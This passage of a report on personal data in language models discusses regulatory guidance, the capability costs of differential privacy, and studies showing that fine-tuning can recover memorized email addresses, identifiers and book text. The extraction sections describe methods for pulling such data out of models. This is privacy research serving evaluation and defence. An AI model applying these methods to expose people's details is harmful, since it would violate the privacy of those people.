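The developer has to demonstrate this with evidence, as IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains. A guarantee like VaultGemma's would help, especially for people whose data occurs in one sequence. But an average over a million random passages would not be enough, since people whose details occur often are most at risk. Asking a model the same thing five times is surely a means people are likely to use, and it raised VaultGemma's exact completions by 29%. A correct guess might also count against the developer, because the second test concerns what queries produce, not how the model arrived at it.

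In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which is meant to give organizations a practical framework for deciding whether data is anonymous. The guidelines would update a 2014 opinion, and the public could comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The Council of Europe, a separate organization with 46 member states, has drafted guidance on how its data protection treaty, Convention 108, applies to language models. Delegations could comment until 25 June (Council of Europe, *Abridged Report* of its June meeting, 2026), and a revised draft followed in August. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports that the guidance interprets the treaty without adding new obligations, and that the committee in charge planned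 to adopt it at its November meeting.

The May version of the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) lists memorization and extraction among the risks that developers should assess before they process any personal data. It calls for continued testing after release because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Under the guidelines, no single technical measure is sufficient, and completing an assessment is not enough to comply. If the assessment shows that the safeguards are inadequate, the developer may have to leave out some of the data, redesign the model or not train it.

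## What the limits cost in capability

Removing repeated copies barely reduces a model's capability and sometimes improves it. A per-person cap reduces capability more, because it discards text that appears nowhere else. Differential privacy (DP) usually reduces it the most, since it adds noise to every training step. The loss from DP depends mainly on how many people are in the data. A keyboard app with millions of users can use DP with no visible loss, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its employees' emails will notice one.

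### Noise and the number of people

In DP-SGD, the noise depends on the clipping limit and the noise multiplier, not on the number of people in the batch, so a larger batch gives a larger sum of gradients with the same noise.

Abadi and colleagues calculated an ε of about 1.26 for a training run with a sampling rate of 1% and a noise multiplier of 4. That ε doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose that in this run each person counts as one unit, the clipping limit is 1, and people's clipped gradients for one particular weight average 0.1.

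| People in the dataset | Average batch | Sum of gradients | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise relative to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |

With 100 times as many people, the noise needed for the same guarantee disturbs the update a hundredth as much, although a dataset of a million people would also need a smaller δ, and so slightly more noise. Training also requires more computation, because the batch grows with the dataset. A developer with only 10,000 people could enlarge the batch by sampling each person more often, but each person would then take part in more steps, so the same guarantee would require more noise.

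An average of 0.1 is high for a large model, because clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, which is spread over all the weights, but every weight receives the full noise. With a billion weights, noise of 4 per weight has a total length of about 126,000, while the gradients of 10,000 people, each clipped to a length of at most 1, add up to a length of at most 10,000. A model can still learn something because random noise partly cancels over many steps, but this gap is one reason privately pretrained models are small.

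Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, worked out how fast the cost falls for simpler, convex learning problems, in which the loss has no misleading low points. For n people with m records each and a model with d weights, they proved that the error of any user-level DP method can be as large as roughly

1/√(mn) + √d / (n × √m × ε)

leaving out constants. The first term is the error from having limited data, which exists without privacy too. The second is the privacy cost. Ten times as many people reduce it to a tenth, whereas ten times as many records from the same people reduce it only to about a third.

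Even that smaller benefit depends on people having similar data. If people's records could differ arbitrarily, collecting more from each person would not reduce the error that privacy protection adds. Real data falls between these extremes, so Levy and colleagues recommend recruiting more people over collecting more from each. They also answered a question that Amin and colleagues had left open, proving that with a fixed number of people the error cannot reach zero, even if each person supplies unlimited records. This minimum error shrinks exponentially as the number of people grows, so it matters only for very small groups.

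Training a language model is not a convex problem, but experiments also suggest that it works better to use more people per step and fewer records from each. Earlier federated experiments on Stack Overflow posts used 1,000 people per step with 256 records each. Charles and colleagues obtained a lower loss for about the same computation with 4,096 people and 64 records each.

### Fine-tuning on people's messages

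Chua and colleagues measured how much the limits reduce capability using the Enron emails, which came from about 18,000 senders, half of whom sent at most two messages. They kept up to ten randomly chosen messages per sender and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 125 million weights, so that the guarantee covered all the messages kept from a sender. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

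| Guarantee for each sender | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.23 | 2.8% |
| ε = 3 | 31.45 | 3.2% |
| ε = 8 | 28.51 | 3.5% |
| No DP | 19.53 | 5.1% |

Perplexity was 80% higher at ε = 1 than without differential privacy. Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 8 removed less than half of that increase, even though ε = 8 guarantees little protection against an attacker who only wants to know whether someone was in the data.

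The same experiments measure the effect of the cap separately from that of the noise. Without noise, lowering the cap from ten messages to two raised perplexity from 19.53 to 23.00. At ε = 1 the change made almost no difference (35.23 against 35.67), because a lower cap also needs less noise. User sampling and careful tuning lowered perplexity at ε = 1 only slightly, to 33.36. User sampling without noise reached 18.64, so the gap between training with and without noise remained about as wide.

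On book summaries, DP appeared to reduce performance much less, with a perplexity of 27.31 at ε = 1 and 25.62 without DP. This is surprising because the dataset had only about 184 books, so the noise should have drowned out most of the signal. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 could already predict the summaries fairly well and had little to gain from fine-tuning, with or without DP.

Charles and colleagues tested whether private fine-tuning is better than no fine-tuning. They first pretrained a model with 350 million weights on web text, after removing pages that overlapped with their fine-tuning data. Otherwise, the model might already have been trained on some of the private text, which would have hidden the benefit of fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the model with user-level DP on Stack Overflow posts and news articles. The fine-tuned model did better than the pretrained one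 in every setting they tried, including at ε = 1.

At ε = 4, the loss on Stack Overflow was roughly 3.3 to 3.5, depending on the amount of computation and how the researchers divided it. That corresponds to a perplexity of about 27 to 33, but the two studies' perplexities are not comparable because they used different text and split it into tokens differently. The main comparison was also with the pretrained model rather than ordinary fine-tuning, so it shows that private fine-tuning is worth doing, but not how much the privacy reduced accuracy.

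The researchers also tested the effect of population size alone. They trained on the same news articles each time and changed only the number of websites assumed in the noise calculation, from 7,417 to 74,170 and then 741,700. The loss fell as the assumed number rose, entirely because of the lower noise.

### Smaller models and larger batches

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned the language, but a model pretrained with DP has to learn everything from noisy updates. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how a developer should use a fixed amount of computation for DP pretraining. They trained BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights and at 18 levels of noise. They fitted a function to the results that predicts the loss for other combinations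 of model size, batch size, number of steps and ε.

The computation for a training run is approximately

operations = 6 × weights × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × steps

If a developer makes the model a tenth as large, the same computing budget allows batches ten times as large, which reduces the noise relative to the signal. McKenna and colleagues found that this trade is usually worthwhile. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary model. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per weight, but for private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. A configuration chosen this way can need 5 to 100 times less computation than a less suitable one.

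More computation helps only up to a point, after which the developer needs more people or a larger ε. The table gives the predicted results at that point, assuming each person contributes one sequence.

| People | Weights, ε = 1 | Sequences per batch, ε = 1 | Loss, ε = 1 | Loss, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 million | 510 | 7.28 | 5.60 |
| 1 million | 4.6 million | 8,200 | 5.89 | 3.61 |
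| 10 million | 17 million | 78,000 | 3.73 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 130 million | 220,000 | 2.26 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

With 100,000 people, a loss of 7.28 means the model gives the right token an average probability of 0.07%, which makes it useless. With a billion people, the average probability is 26%. At ε = 1, computation also increases by a factor of about 6.5 million from the top row to the bottom, so a small organization could not match the last row even if it had the data.

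Throughout the table, training on ten times as many people at ε = 1 gives nearly the same loss as training on the smaller group at ε = 16. A developer who can't find more people will therefore be tempted to weaken the guarantee a great deal, but the benefit is limited. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership tests, the best configuration was still more like the one for ε = 1 than like ordinary training.

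When the guarantee covers everything each person wrote, the relevant row is the one for the number of people, not the number of records. If ten million people wrote a billion sequences, the row for ten million applies, with a loss of 3.73 instead of 1.36. McKenna and colleagues estimate that with a billion people's data, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations, the best model would have a billion weights. Ordinary scaling laws suggest about 20 billion weights for a similar amount of computation.

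These figures are predictions from models that were all trained with batches of 1,024 sequences. The researchers assumed that a larger batch would affect the loss only by reducing the relative noise. When they checked, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same relative noise, and they could not fully explain why. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the advice to use small models and very large batches worked when Google followed it.

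### VaultGemma's scores

Google used a revised version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction, according to *VaultGemma*. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, or 53,000 per weight, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the formula above. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the same computation would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights.

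Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that it could use larger batches. This is a drawback in itself, because the model never trained on longer text.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
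| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Compared with Gemma 3, VaultGemma did worst on TriviaQA, where it answered about 28% as many questions correctly. The other tests in the table offer a choice of answers, so a model can score 25% or more by guessing. TriviaQA offers no choices and mostly tests whether the model has learned particular facts.

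Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 has nothing to do with privacy, because Gemma 3 is a newer model with an improved training method, while VaultGemma uses the data and older method of Gemma 2. In its blog post *VaultGemma*, Google describes the model as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The table's comparison with GPT-2, which dates from 2019, broadly supports that, although GPT-2 did clearly better on HellaSwag and worse on TriviaQA.

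All this provides only record-level protection. Achieving ε = 2 for everything one person wrote would require more noise, many more people, or a worse model.

No developer appears to have released a language model larger than VaultGemma in 2026 that was pretrained entirely with DP. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of DP at production scale. The talk was mostly about fine-tuning on a company's own data with JAX Privacy, the open-source software used to train VaultGemma.

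### Rare cases and small groups

An average loss does not show who is worse off. Training on more people's data reduces the noise relative to what those people have in common, but it does not make a fact about one person easier to learn. The guarantee is meant to keep such facts hard to learn, but rare information is not always private, and some of it is useful.

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that an accurate model sometimes has to memorize single examples. Real data often has a long tail, with many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. Suppose a dataset has a million records, and 100,000 rare kinds of example each make up one millionth of all data, or 10% together. By chance, about 37% of these kinds will appear exactly once in the dataset. A model that cannot learn from a single example will do badly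 on those kinds, which make up about 3.7% of future cases.

A record that appears only once in the training data might represent a kind of case that will come up again, or it might be a mistake that won't. If nothing in the data distinguishes the two, the most accurate strategy is to memorize both. Differential privacy (DP) rules out that strategy because it limits how much a model can learn from any one record.

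Feldman proved this for an idealized classification problem in which learning about one rare kind of example doesn't help with the others. A language model can often use what it has learned from related cases, so the loss may be smaller in practice. The argument is strongest for arbitrary facts, such as a little-known author's birthplace, which a model can't work out from related text.

Small groups of people face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 1% of the people in the earlier example write in a regional dialect, and some weights matter only for that dialect. In a batch of 10,000 people, the 100 dialect writers would contribute a total gradient of 10 to such a weight, against noise of 4. The noise would be only 0.4% of the signal that everyone shares but 40% of the dialect writers' signal, as if they were in a dataset of 10,000 people.

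Clipping can make this worse. Unfamiliar writing tends to produce long gradients because the model predicts it badly, and clipping removes more from long gradients than from short ones. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. In one experiment, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for Black faces than for white faces, and DP widened the gap. A developer who checks only the average score could miss such a gap.

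Public figures raise a different problem, because thousands of people write about them. User-level DP protects each of those writers, but the model can still learn facts that many of them mention. A person-level guarantee that counted every record about a head of state would limit what the model could learn about that person, just as it would for a private individual. If a model trained without those records would name the country's president correctly 1% of the time, then at ε = 1 including them could raise that to at most 2.7%, plus δ. A developer could exempt public figures, but would have to decide who counts as one without using the private data, which would be hard for someone like a local shopkeeper who was briefly in the news.

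### When a model invents what it did not learn

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that privately trained models tend to produce false statements about facts they have not learned, rather than leaving those facts out or answering "I don't know". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The test articles included 124 on AI and 231 on science, all written after GPT-J's training data ended. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens.

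They then gave the model an article's title and asked it to write the article. Another language model split the result into separate claims and checked each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that passed.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
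| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on the AI articles by 4.8 percentage points. With differential privacy (DP) at ε = 16, the gain was 0.9 points, and at ε = 8 the model did slightly worse than before fine-tuning. The science articles covered more topics that were already in other text GPT-J had been trained on, and on those articles the private models kept a little over a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The differences are small, and the difference between ε = 16 and no DP on the AI articles was not statistically significant.

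Five computer science students who checked claims from 30 of the AI articles found a larger effect. In the half where both models had scored well on the automated test, the real article supported 54% of the claims from the model without DP and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. The students agreed with one another much more often than with the automated checker, so their results deserve more weight, although 30 articles is a small sample.

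On the science articles, the model with ε = 16 often had a lower perplexity than the model without DP, even though it made more false claims. Two models can predict ordinary wording equally well but differ in how often they get a name or a date right. The fine-tuning studies above measured only loss or perplexity, so they could have missed a similar increase in false claims.

Private fine-tuning made the model worse at learning new information but did not seem to damage what it already knew. On Wikipedia articles from GPT-J's original training data, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between the models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy.

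The effect was larger in pretraining. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, had its claims about the science articles judged correct 39.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2, which trained on the same data but has about twice as many weights. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predates the articles. VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles but gained no measurable advantage from them. On the AI articles, VaultGemma scored much higher than GPT-2, 43.2% to 27.7%, so differential privacy had not entirely prevented it from learning about newer topics.

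One likely cause is that noise spreads a model's predictions over more words, which makes it more likely to pick a wrong name when it has to produce one. The private models needed a larger set of candidate tokens to account for 90% of the probability. The researchers also tested the effect in a small model that predicts each word from the one before it, using invented statements about which food a person eats and where. Adding noise to its word counts gave some probability to combinations that never occurred in the data, and the share of false statements rose with the noise.

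The researchers also tested how often a fact has to occur before a private model can learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without DP, one occurrence per pass was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 per pass, or 900 exposures in total. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts at any frequency they tried. They tested only five facts at each frequency, so the thresholds are rough. A GPT-2 model that started from random weights did worse, which suggests that pretraining makes new facts easier to learn despite the noise.

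A model trained with these limits is unlikely to learn the address of someone who appears in one or two records, which partly benefits that person. But the model may give a false address when someone asks for it. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could teach private models to decline such questions, but they expect it could reduce the problem without removing it.

### Keyboards with millions of users

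User-level DP works well when a small model learns a narrow task from a very large number of people. The best-known case is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses language models to suggest the next word. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than 30 such models with user-level DP by February 2024. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, their ε values ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. In tests with users, the models did about as well as the ones they replaced, or better.

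The developers begin with a model pretrained on public web text. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that this appears to be the first use of pretraining for a DP model that learns directly from users' data. They then use public datasets to measure how much noise, relative to the signal, the model can tolerate. Finally, they increase the number of phones in each round, which allows more noise at the same ratio, until they reach the ε they want or run out of phones.

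Brazil's Portuguese model reached ε = 0.994. Each of its 2,000 rounds used more than 12,000 phones, and no phone took part more than twice, so training must have involved at least 12 million phones. Spain has fewer users, and its model started at ε = 8.9 in 2022. Better methods later reduced that to 5.37 and then 3.42. Xu and Zhang call a guarantee of ε = 1 strong and one of about 10 reasonable. Calling 10 reasonable relies partly on audits that suggest real attacks achieve less than the mathematical limit allows, because an ε of 10 rules out very little by itself.

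In October 2026, Google announced a system that makes better use of the same population of phones. In the older system, phones computed the updates themselves and had to be charging and on Wi-Fi when the server needed them. For a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Google's servers process the data inside trusted execution environments, protected hardware that hides the data from the company and can prove which program it is running. Google publishes the permitted programs, so outsiders can check that they add the noise. For the Japanese model, Google received 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

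Having all the data in advance lets the software spread each person's contributions evenly. One English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 people in each, which took 32.5 million contributions. With 11.8 million uploads, nobody had to contribute more than three times. In the old system, some phones could have contributed eight times, with shorter gaps between turns. The new system therefore needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54 to give the same guarantee. The number of people per round divided by the noise multiplier, which Daly and colleagues use as a measure of signal, rose from about 680 to 1,260.

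This also explains why a little more training can require a sudden jump in noise. Ten million people can supply 10 million contributions by contributing once each, but one more contribution requires somebody to contribute a second time. The guarantee must then cover two contributions from everyone, which takes more noise. Daly and colleagues advise stopping training just before such a jump.

Google tested the new English model on groups of 3.5 million phones. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected its suggestions stayed about the same as with the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The privacy budget, measured in zCDP, was about a third as large (0.215 instead of 0.641). A standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives an ε of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one, so the bound on ε fell by a little less than half.

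The largest model that Google has trained this way has 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Larger models would probably need specialized chips inside the protected hardware and faster links between machines. Current trusted execution environments also have known security weaknesses. The guarantee covers only what each person typed on their own phone, not what their friends typed about them.

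### Private synthetic text

A developer who needs a larger model can use DP to produce training data instead. The developer fine-tunes a generator on private text with DP, uses it to write new text, and then trains other models on that text in the ordinary way. Those later steps are post-processing, meaning they do not use the private data again, so the original guarantee still holds. Training more models on the new text adds no privacy loss, and those models can be much larger than one that DP could train directly.

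McKenna and colleagues point out that a chatbot company's user conversations resemble real use more closely than web text does, so they could help it generate realistic synthetic data. But a model trained directly on those conversations may memorize what people said. *DP-RFT* (2026) proposes using private reinforcement learning to train the model that generates the synthetic data. This method rewards the model for good outputs instead of showing it the text to copy.

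The generator still has the weaknesses of a private model. Ramesh and colleagues designed their fine-tuning experiments to resemble this use, so their results apply directly. Synthetic medical notes might have the right style and common symptoms but omit a rare disease or attach the wrong drug to it. A model trained without noise on those notes could then learn the errors very well. Synthetic text is therefore safer for teaching a model how people phrase requests than for teaching it facts.

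The guarantee also applies to whatever unit the developer chose for the generator. If that unit is everything one person wrote, training again requires data from many people, although a pretrained generator has less to learn from them because pretraining already covered the language.

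## What fine-tuning after release can undo

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further on data of their choosing. This provably cannot weaken a differential privacy (DP) guarantee that covered Ana's original records, as long as nobody uses the protected data again. Experiments show that further training can bring back details the model had memorized but no longer output, though some headline figures overstate how many. Someone could also add information about Ana to a model that had never trained on any, and nothing a developer does to the original data can prevent that.

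### Why a DP guarantee survives

Whatever someone does to a privately trained model, the guarantee for the original data keeps the same ε and δ, provided that the later steps don't use that data. Researchers call this property post-processing.

The proof is short. Let M be the private training procedure and F the later fine-tuning, including the new data it uses. Choose any set T of fine-tuned models, such as those that output Ana's phone number, and let S be the set of original models that F would turn into a member of T. Then

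Pr[F(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S]

≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

= e^ε × Pr[F(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

The two equalities hold because the fine-tuned model is in T exactly when the original model was in S. The inequality is the original guarantee, which applies to every set S. If F involves random choices, such as the order of the fine-tuning examples, the inequality holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore also on average over them.

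The proof places no restriction on F, so it covers a hobbyist's adapter as well as an attacker with unlimited computing power who fine-tunes the model to recover Ana's records. But it relies on a guarantee for the full set of weights, not only for a server's answers.

Fine-tuning can raise Ana's risk even while the guarantee holds. Suppose it teaches a model how Ana's employer forms its email addresses. A model that never trained on her data might then output her address 10% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model that did train on her data could output it up to 27% of the time. Before fine-tuning, both figures might have been close to zero.

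Fine-tuning doesn't change the privacy unit, so a fine-tuned version of VaultGemma still has a guarantee for each sequence, not for each person. A model that a developer protected only with deduplication or a per-person cap has no guarantee that could carry over to fine-tuned versions.

### When a developer uses the same data twice

A developer might pretrain a model on people's messages and later fine-tune it on the same messages to improve its answers. Fine-tuning then depends on the protected data, so the proof above no longer applies. The proof also doesn't apply if the developer looks at the protected data to choose fine-tuning examples, or tests on it to decide when to stop.

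If both runs are private, their ε values add up. Suppose the first run, M₁, produces model w and the second, M₂, starts from w and produces model v. Leaving δ aside, the probability of getting both models from dataset D is

Pr[M₁(D) = w] × Pr[M₂(D, w) = v]

≤ e^(ε₁) × Pr[M₁(D′) = w] × e^(ε₂) × Pr[M₂(D′, w) = v]

The two multipliers combine to e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the pair of runs has a guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂. The values of δ also add. This is called composition. The table shows the combined guarantee for a person whose data a developer uses for pretraining at ε = 2 and then for several fine-tuning runs at ε = 1 each.

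| Fine-tuning runs on the same data | Total ε | Multiplier, e^ε | Highest belief for an attacker who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The privacy losses from repeated fine-tuning runs on the same data add up, whether each run continues from the last or produces a separate adapter, because an attacker can download all the results and compare them. When there are many runs, more careful accounting can give a lower total than simple addition, as it does for the many steps within one run. But if the developer fine-tunes on that data even once without differential privacy, the total privacy loss has no finite limit.

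The ε values of the two runs add up only for people whose data is in both. If a company pretrains on web text at ε = 2 and a hospital fine-tunes on its patients' notes at ε = 1, a patient who also appears in the web text has a total of 3, and everyone else keeps the value for the run they were in. Both values must cover the same unit before they can be added. If the company's ε = 2 covers one sequence and Ana is in ten of them, the pretraining value to add for her is about 20, by group privacy.

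### Addresses that a model seemed to have forgotten

Most released models have no differential privacy guarantee, so fine-tuning could reveal much more than the original model did. Training on new material often makes a neural network worse at earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that no longer gives Ana's address when asked may have lost it, or may still store it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve.

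Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, tried to tell these apart. They trained GPT-2 models on datasets that contained personal details, and then on Wikipedia articles until the models rarely gave the details correctly. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 of the original pairs, such as a name and its email address, and tested them on the others. The results for the largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, differed greatly by kind of detail.

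| Detail requested | Share recovered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Email addresses in the Enron data | 35.2% |
| Enron email addresses outside the company | 3.7% |
| Locations linked to people in European human rights cases | 6.2% |
| Social security numbers linked to usernames | 2.1% |

The first figure is the least informative. Many Enron addresses follow a pattern based on the employee's name, which a model can learn from 30 examples, so Chen and colleagues added the test of outside addresses. The lowest figure is better evidence that fine-tuning revived memorized data, because nobody can work out a nine-digit number from a username. In the three harder tests, fine-tuning increased recovery about 20 or 30 times, though from almost nothing.

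After being fine-tuned on ten pairs of Enron names and email addresses through OpenAI's own service, GPT-3.5 produced 699 of 1,000 other Enron addresses. Many of those were presumably guesses based on the company's address format, not memorized training data.

Chen and colleagues also compared the smallest model's internal representations at each stage. Training on Wikipedia articles had changed the representations of names and addresses in the last layer, but left them largely unchanged in most others. Fine-tuning on 0.1% of the pairs reversed most of that change, including for pairs outside that 0.1%. This suggests that the model had mainly lost the ability to express the information, but similar representations don't prove that it still held any particular address.

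### A matched model that had never seen the addresses

The best way to tell revived memories from guesses is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that was never trained on the tested data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses derived from the Enron data, then on Wikipedia text, and tested them on 100 of the pairs. The control model had the same training except for those 100 pairs.

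Their fine-tuning used no real private data. The model produced candidate addresses, and the researchers trained a small adapter on the 50 to which the model assigned the highest probability. They then added the same adapters to both models. These are the results for GPT-2 Medium.

| Model | Targets recovered before | Targets recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Had trained on the 100 pairs | 42% | 63% |
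| Had never trained on them | 13% | 13% |

The second row shows how many addresses a model can guess after learning the pattern from other people's addresses. The researchers had derived each name from the address itself, so a rate of 13% is not surprising. The adapters did not raise that model's rate, so the rise of 21 percentage points in the other model depended on its earlier training.

The adapters could expose people's addresses without being trained on any information about those people. When Li and colleagues instead trained them on addresses the model had generated for invented people, recovery still rose to 57%, although none of the target addresses appeared in the training data. Shuffling the names among the requests made no difference on average, but replacing the requests with a generic one eliminated the benefit. Fine-tuning apparently reactivated the task of giving someone's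 address, which made addresses already stored in the model easier to retrieve.

GPT-2 Medium gained the most of the six models tested, and the other five gained between 6 and 17 points. Much of the effect also came from the regular form of the addresses. Recovery weakened sharply when the researchers paired names with random 12-character strings. That is reassuring for phone numbers, which have no connection to their owners' names, although Chen and colleagues' results on social security numbers show that such details can sometimes be recovered.

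Recovery also depended on how the model had come to withhold the addresses. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method, which trains a finished model to stop giving particular answers. A moderate version left 71.0% of the addresses recoverable, and the adapters raised that only to 71.3%. A stronger version still left 32.0% recoverable, but the adapters did not increase that share. The stronger version therefore hid more addresses than ordinary forgetting did, and hid them more durably.

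These models had trained directly on a list of names and addresses shortly before the test. A large web model trains on far more text, which may include Ana's address only once, so the percentages don't apply to it. Extraction tests should still include fine-tuned versions of the model, because a developer who checked GPT-2 Medium only at release would have found 42 exposed addresses, while fine-tuning with a small adapter could expose 63.

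The matched model also shows that if a cap happens to remove every record containing Ana's address, later fine-tuning can only help a model guess the address. If one such record stays, only differential privacy would limit that record's effect, and the limit would still hold after this kind of fine-tuning.

### The dispute over books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books, with single passages running to more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. They conclude that the books were already in the models' weights and that fine-tuning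 restored access to them.

Cooper criticized this study's short matches because it counted every run of at least five matching words as covered text. Each summary was about half as long as its excerpt and kept the events in order.

Cooper objects that a capable model could produce many such runs from the summary alone. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk to the marsh at night, a model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized it. The researchers removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but this sentence would remain because the summary arranges its words differently.

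As a remedy, Cooper proposes repeating the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Any coverage of those books would have to come from chance or from the prompt. Liu and colleagues did test a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories instead of real novels, and they describe the result as near-zero extraction. By their own measure, its output still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper argues that they can't treat this score as almost nothing in a control while treating the same score as a fifth of a book in the main results.

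Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Cooper directly. The current version of their paper does not cite Cooper's criticism, but it includes several checks relevant to it. One groups the covered words by the length of the longest matching run each word belongs to.

| Length of run | Fine-tuned on a different author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
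| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Average coverage was 48.5% of a book in the first group and 35.2% in the second, but runs of at least 50 words covered only about 3% of a typical book in the first group and less than 1% in the second. That supports Cooper's view that the headline measure is little help in understanding most books. For a few famous books, the share was much higher. With GPT-4o, such runs covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, which neither chance nor a summary could explain.

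Another check compared each book with the models' outputs for unrelated books. Those outputs covered 11.1% of the book on average, so common phrases alone account for a noticeable part of the scores. This check can't measure leakage from the prompt, because the prompts described other books.

The researchers also found almost no correlation between how much of an excerpt its summary revealed and the longest run the models reproduced, so leakage is an unlikely source of the long runs. The check used only the longest match for each excerpt, so it does not settle where the five-word matches came from. The control Cooper asked for, with books the models could not have trained on, is still missing.

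Cooper accepts the long runs of text as genuine extraction and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in the leading models. Cooper had already worked with colleagues who extracted passages of newspaper articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it. The two sides disagree about how much of each book the models had memorized and whether the output could replace the book for a reader. Cooper estimates that the experiments on GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 and points out that the result was scattered passages that nobody could put in order without owning the book.

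Liu and colleagues' most direct evidence that memorized text can be hidden comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because its developer published the weights from before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The original version reproduced a run of 2,680 words. Chatbot training lowered coverage of the tested books to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The five-word measure inflates all these scores somewhat, but that should matter less when comparing versions of one model on the same books.

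One sentence can be enough to harm Ana, so whether an output could replace a book is irrelevant to her. The false matches matter more, because a researcher would need a matched control like Li and colleagues' to tell whether a model had remembered a short detail about her or guessed it. Fame also made a large difference, as books with more ratings on the website Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (a correlation of 0.70). No private person's writing is on as many sites as *Twilight*.

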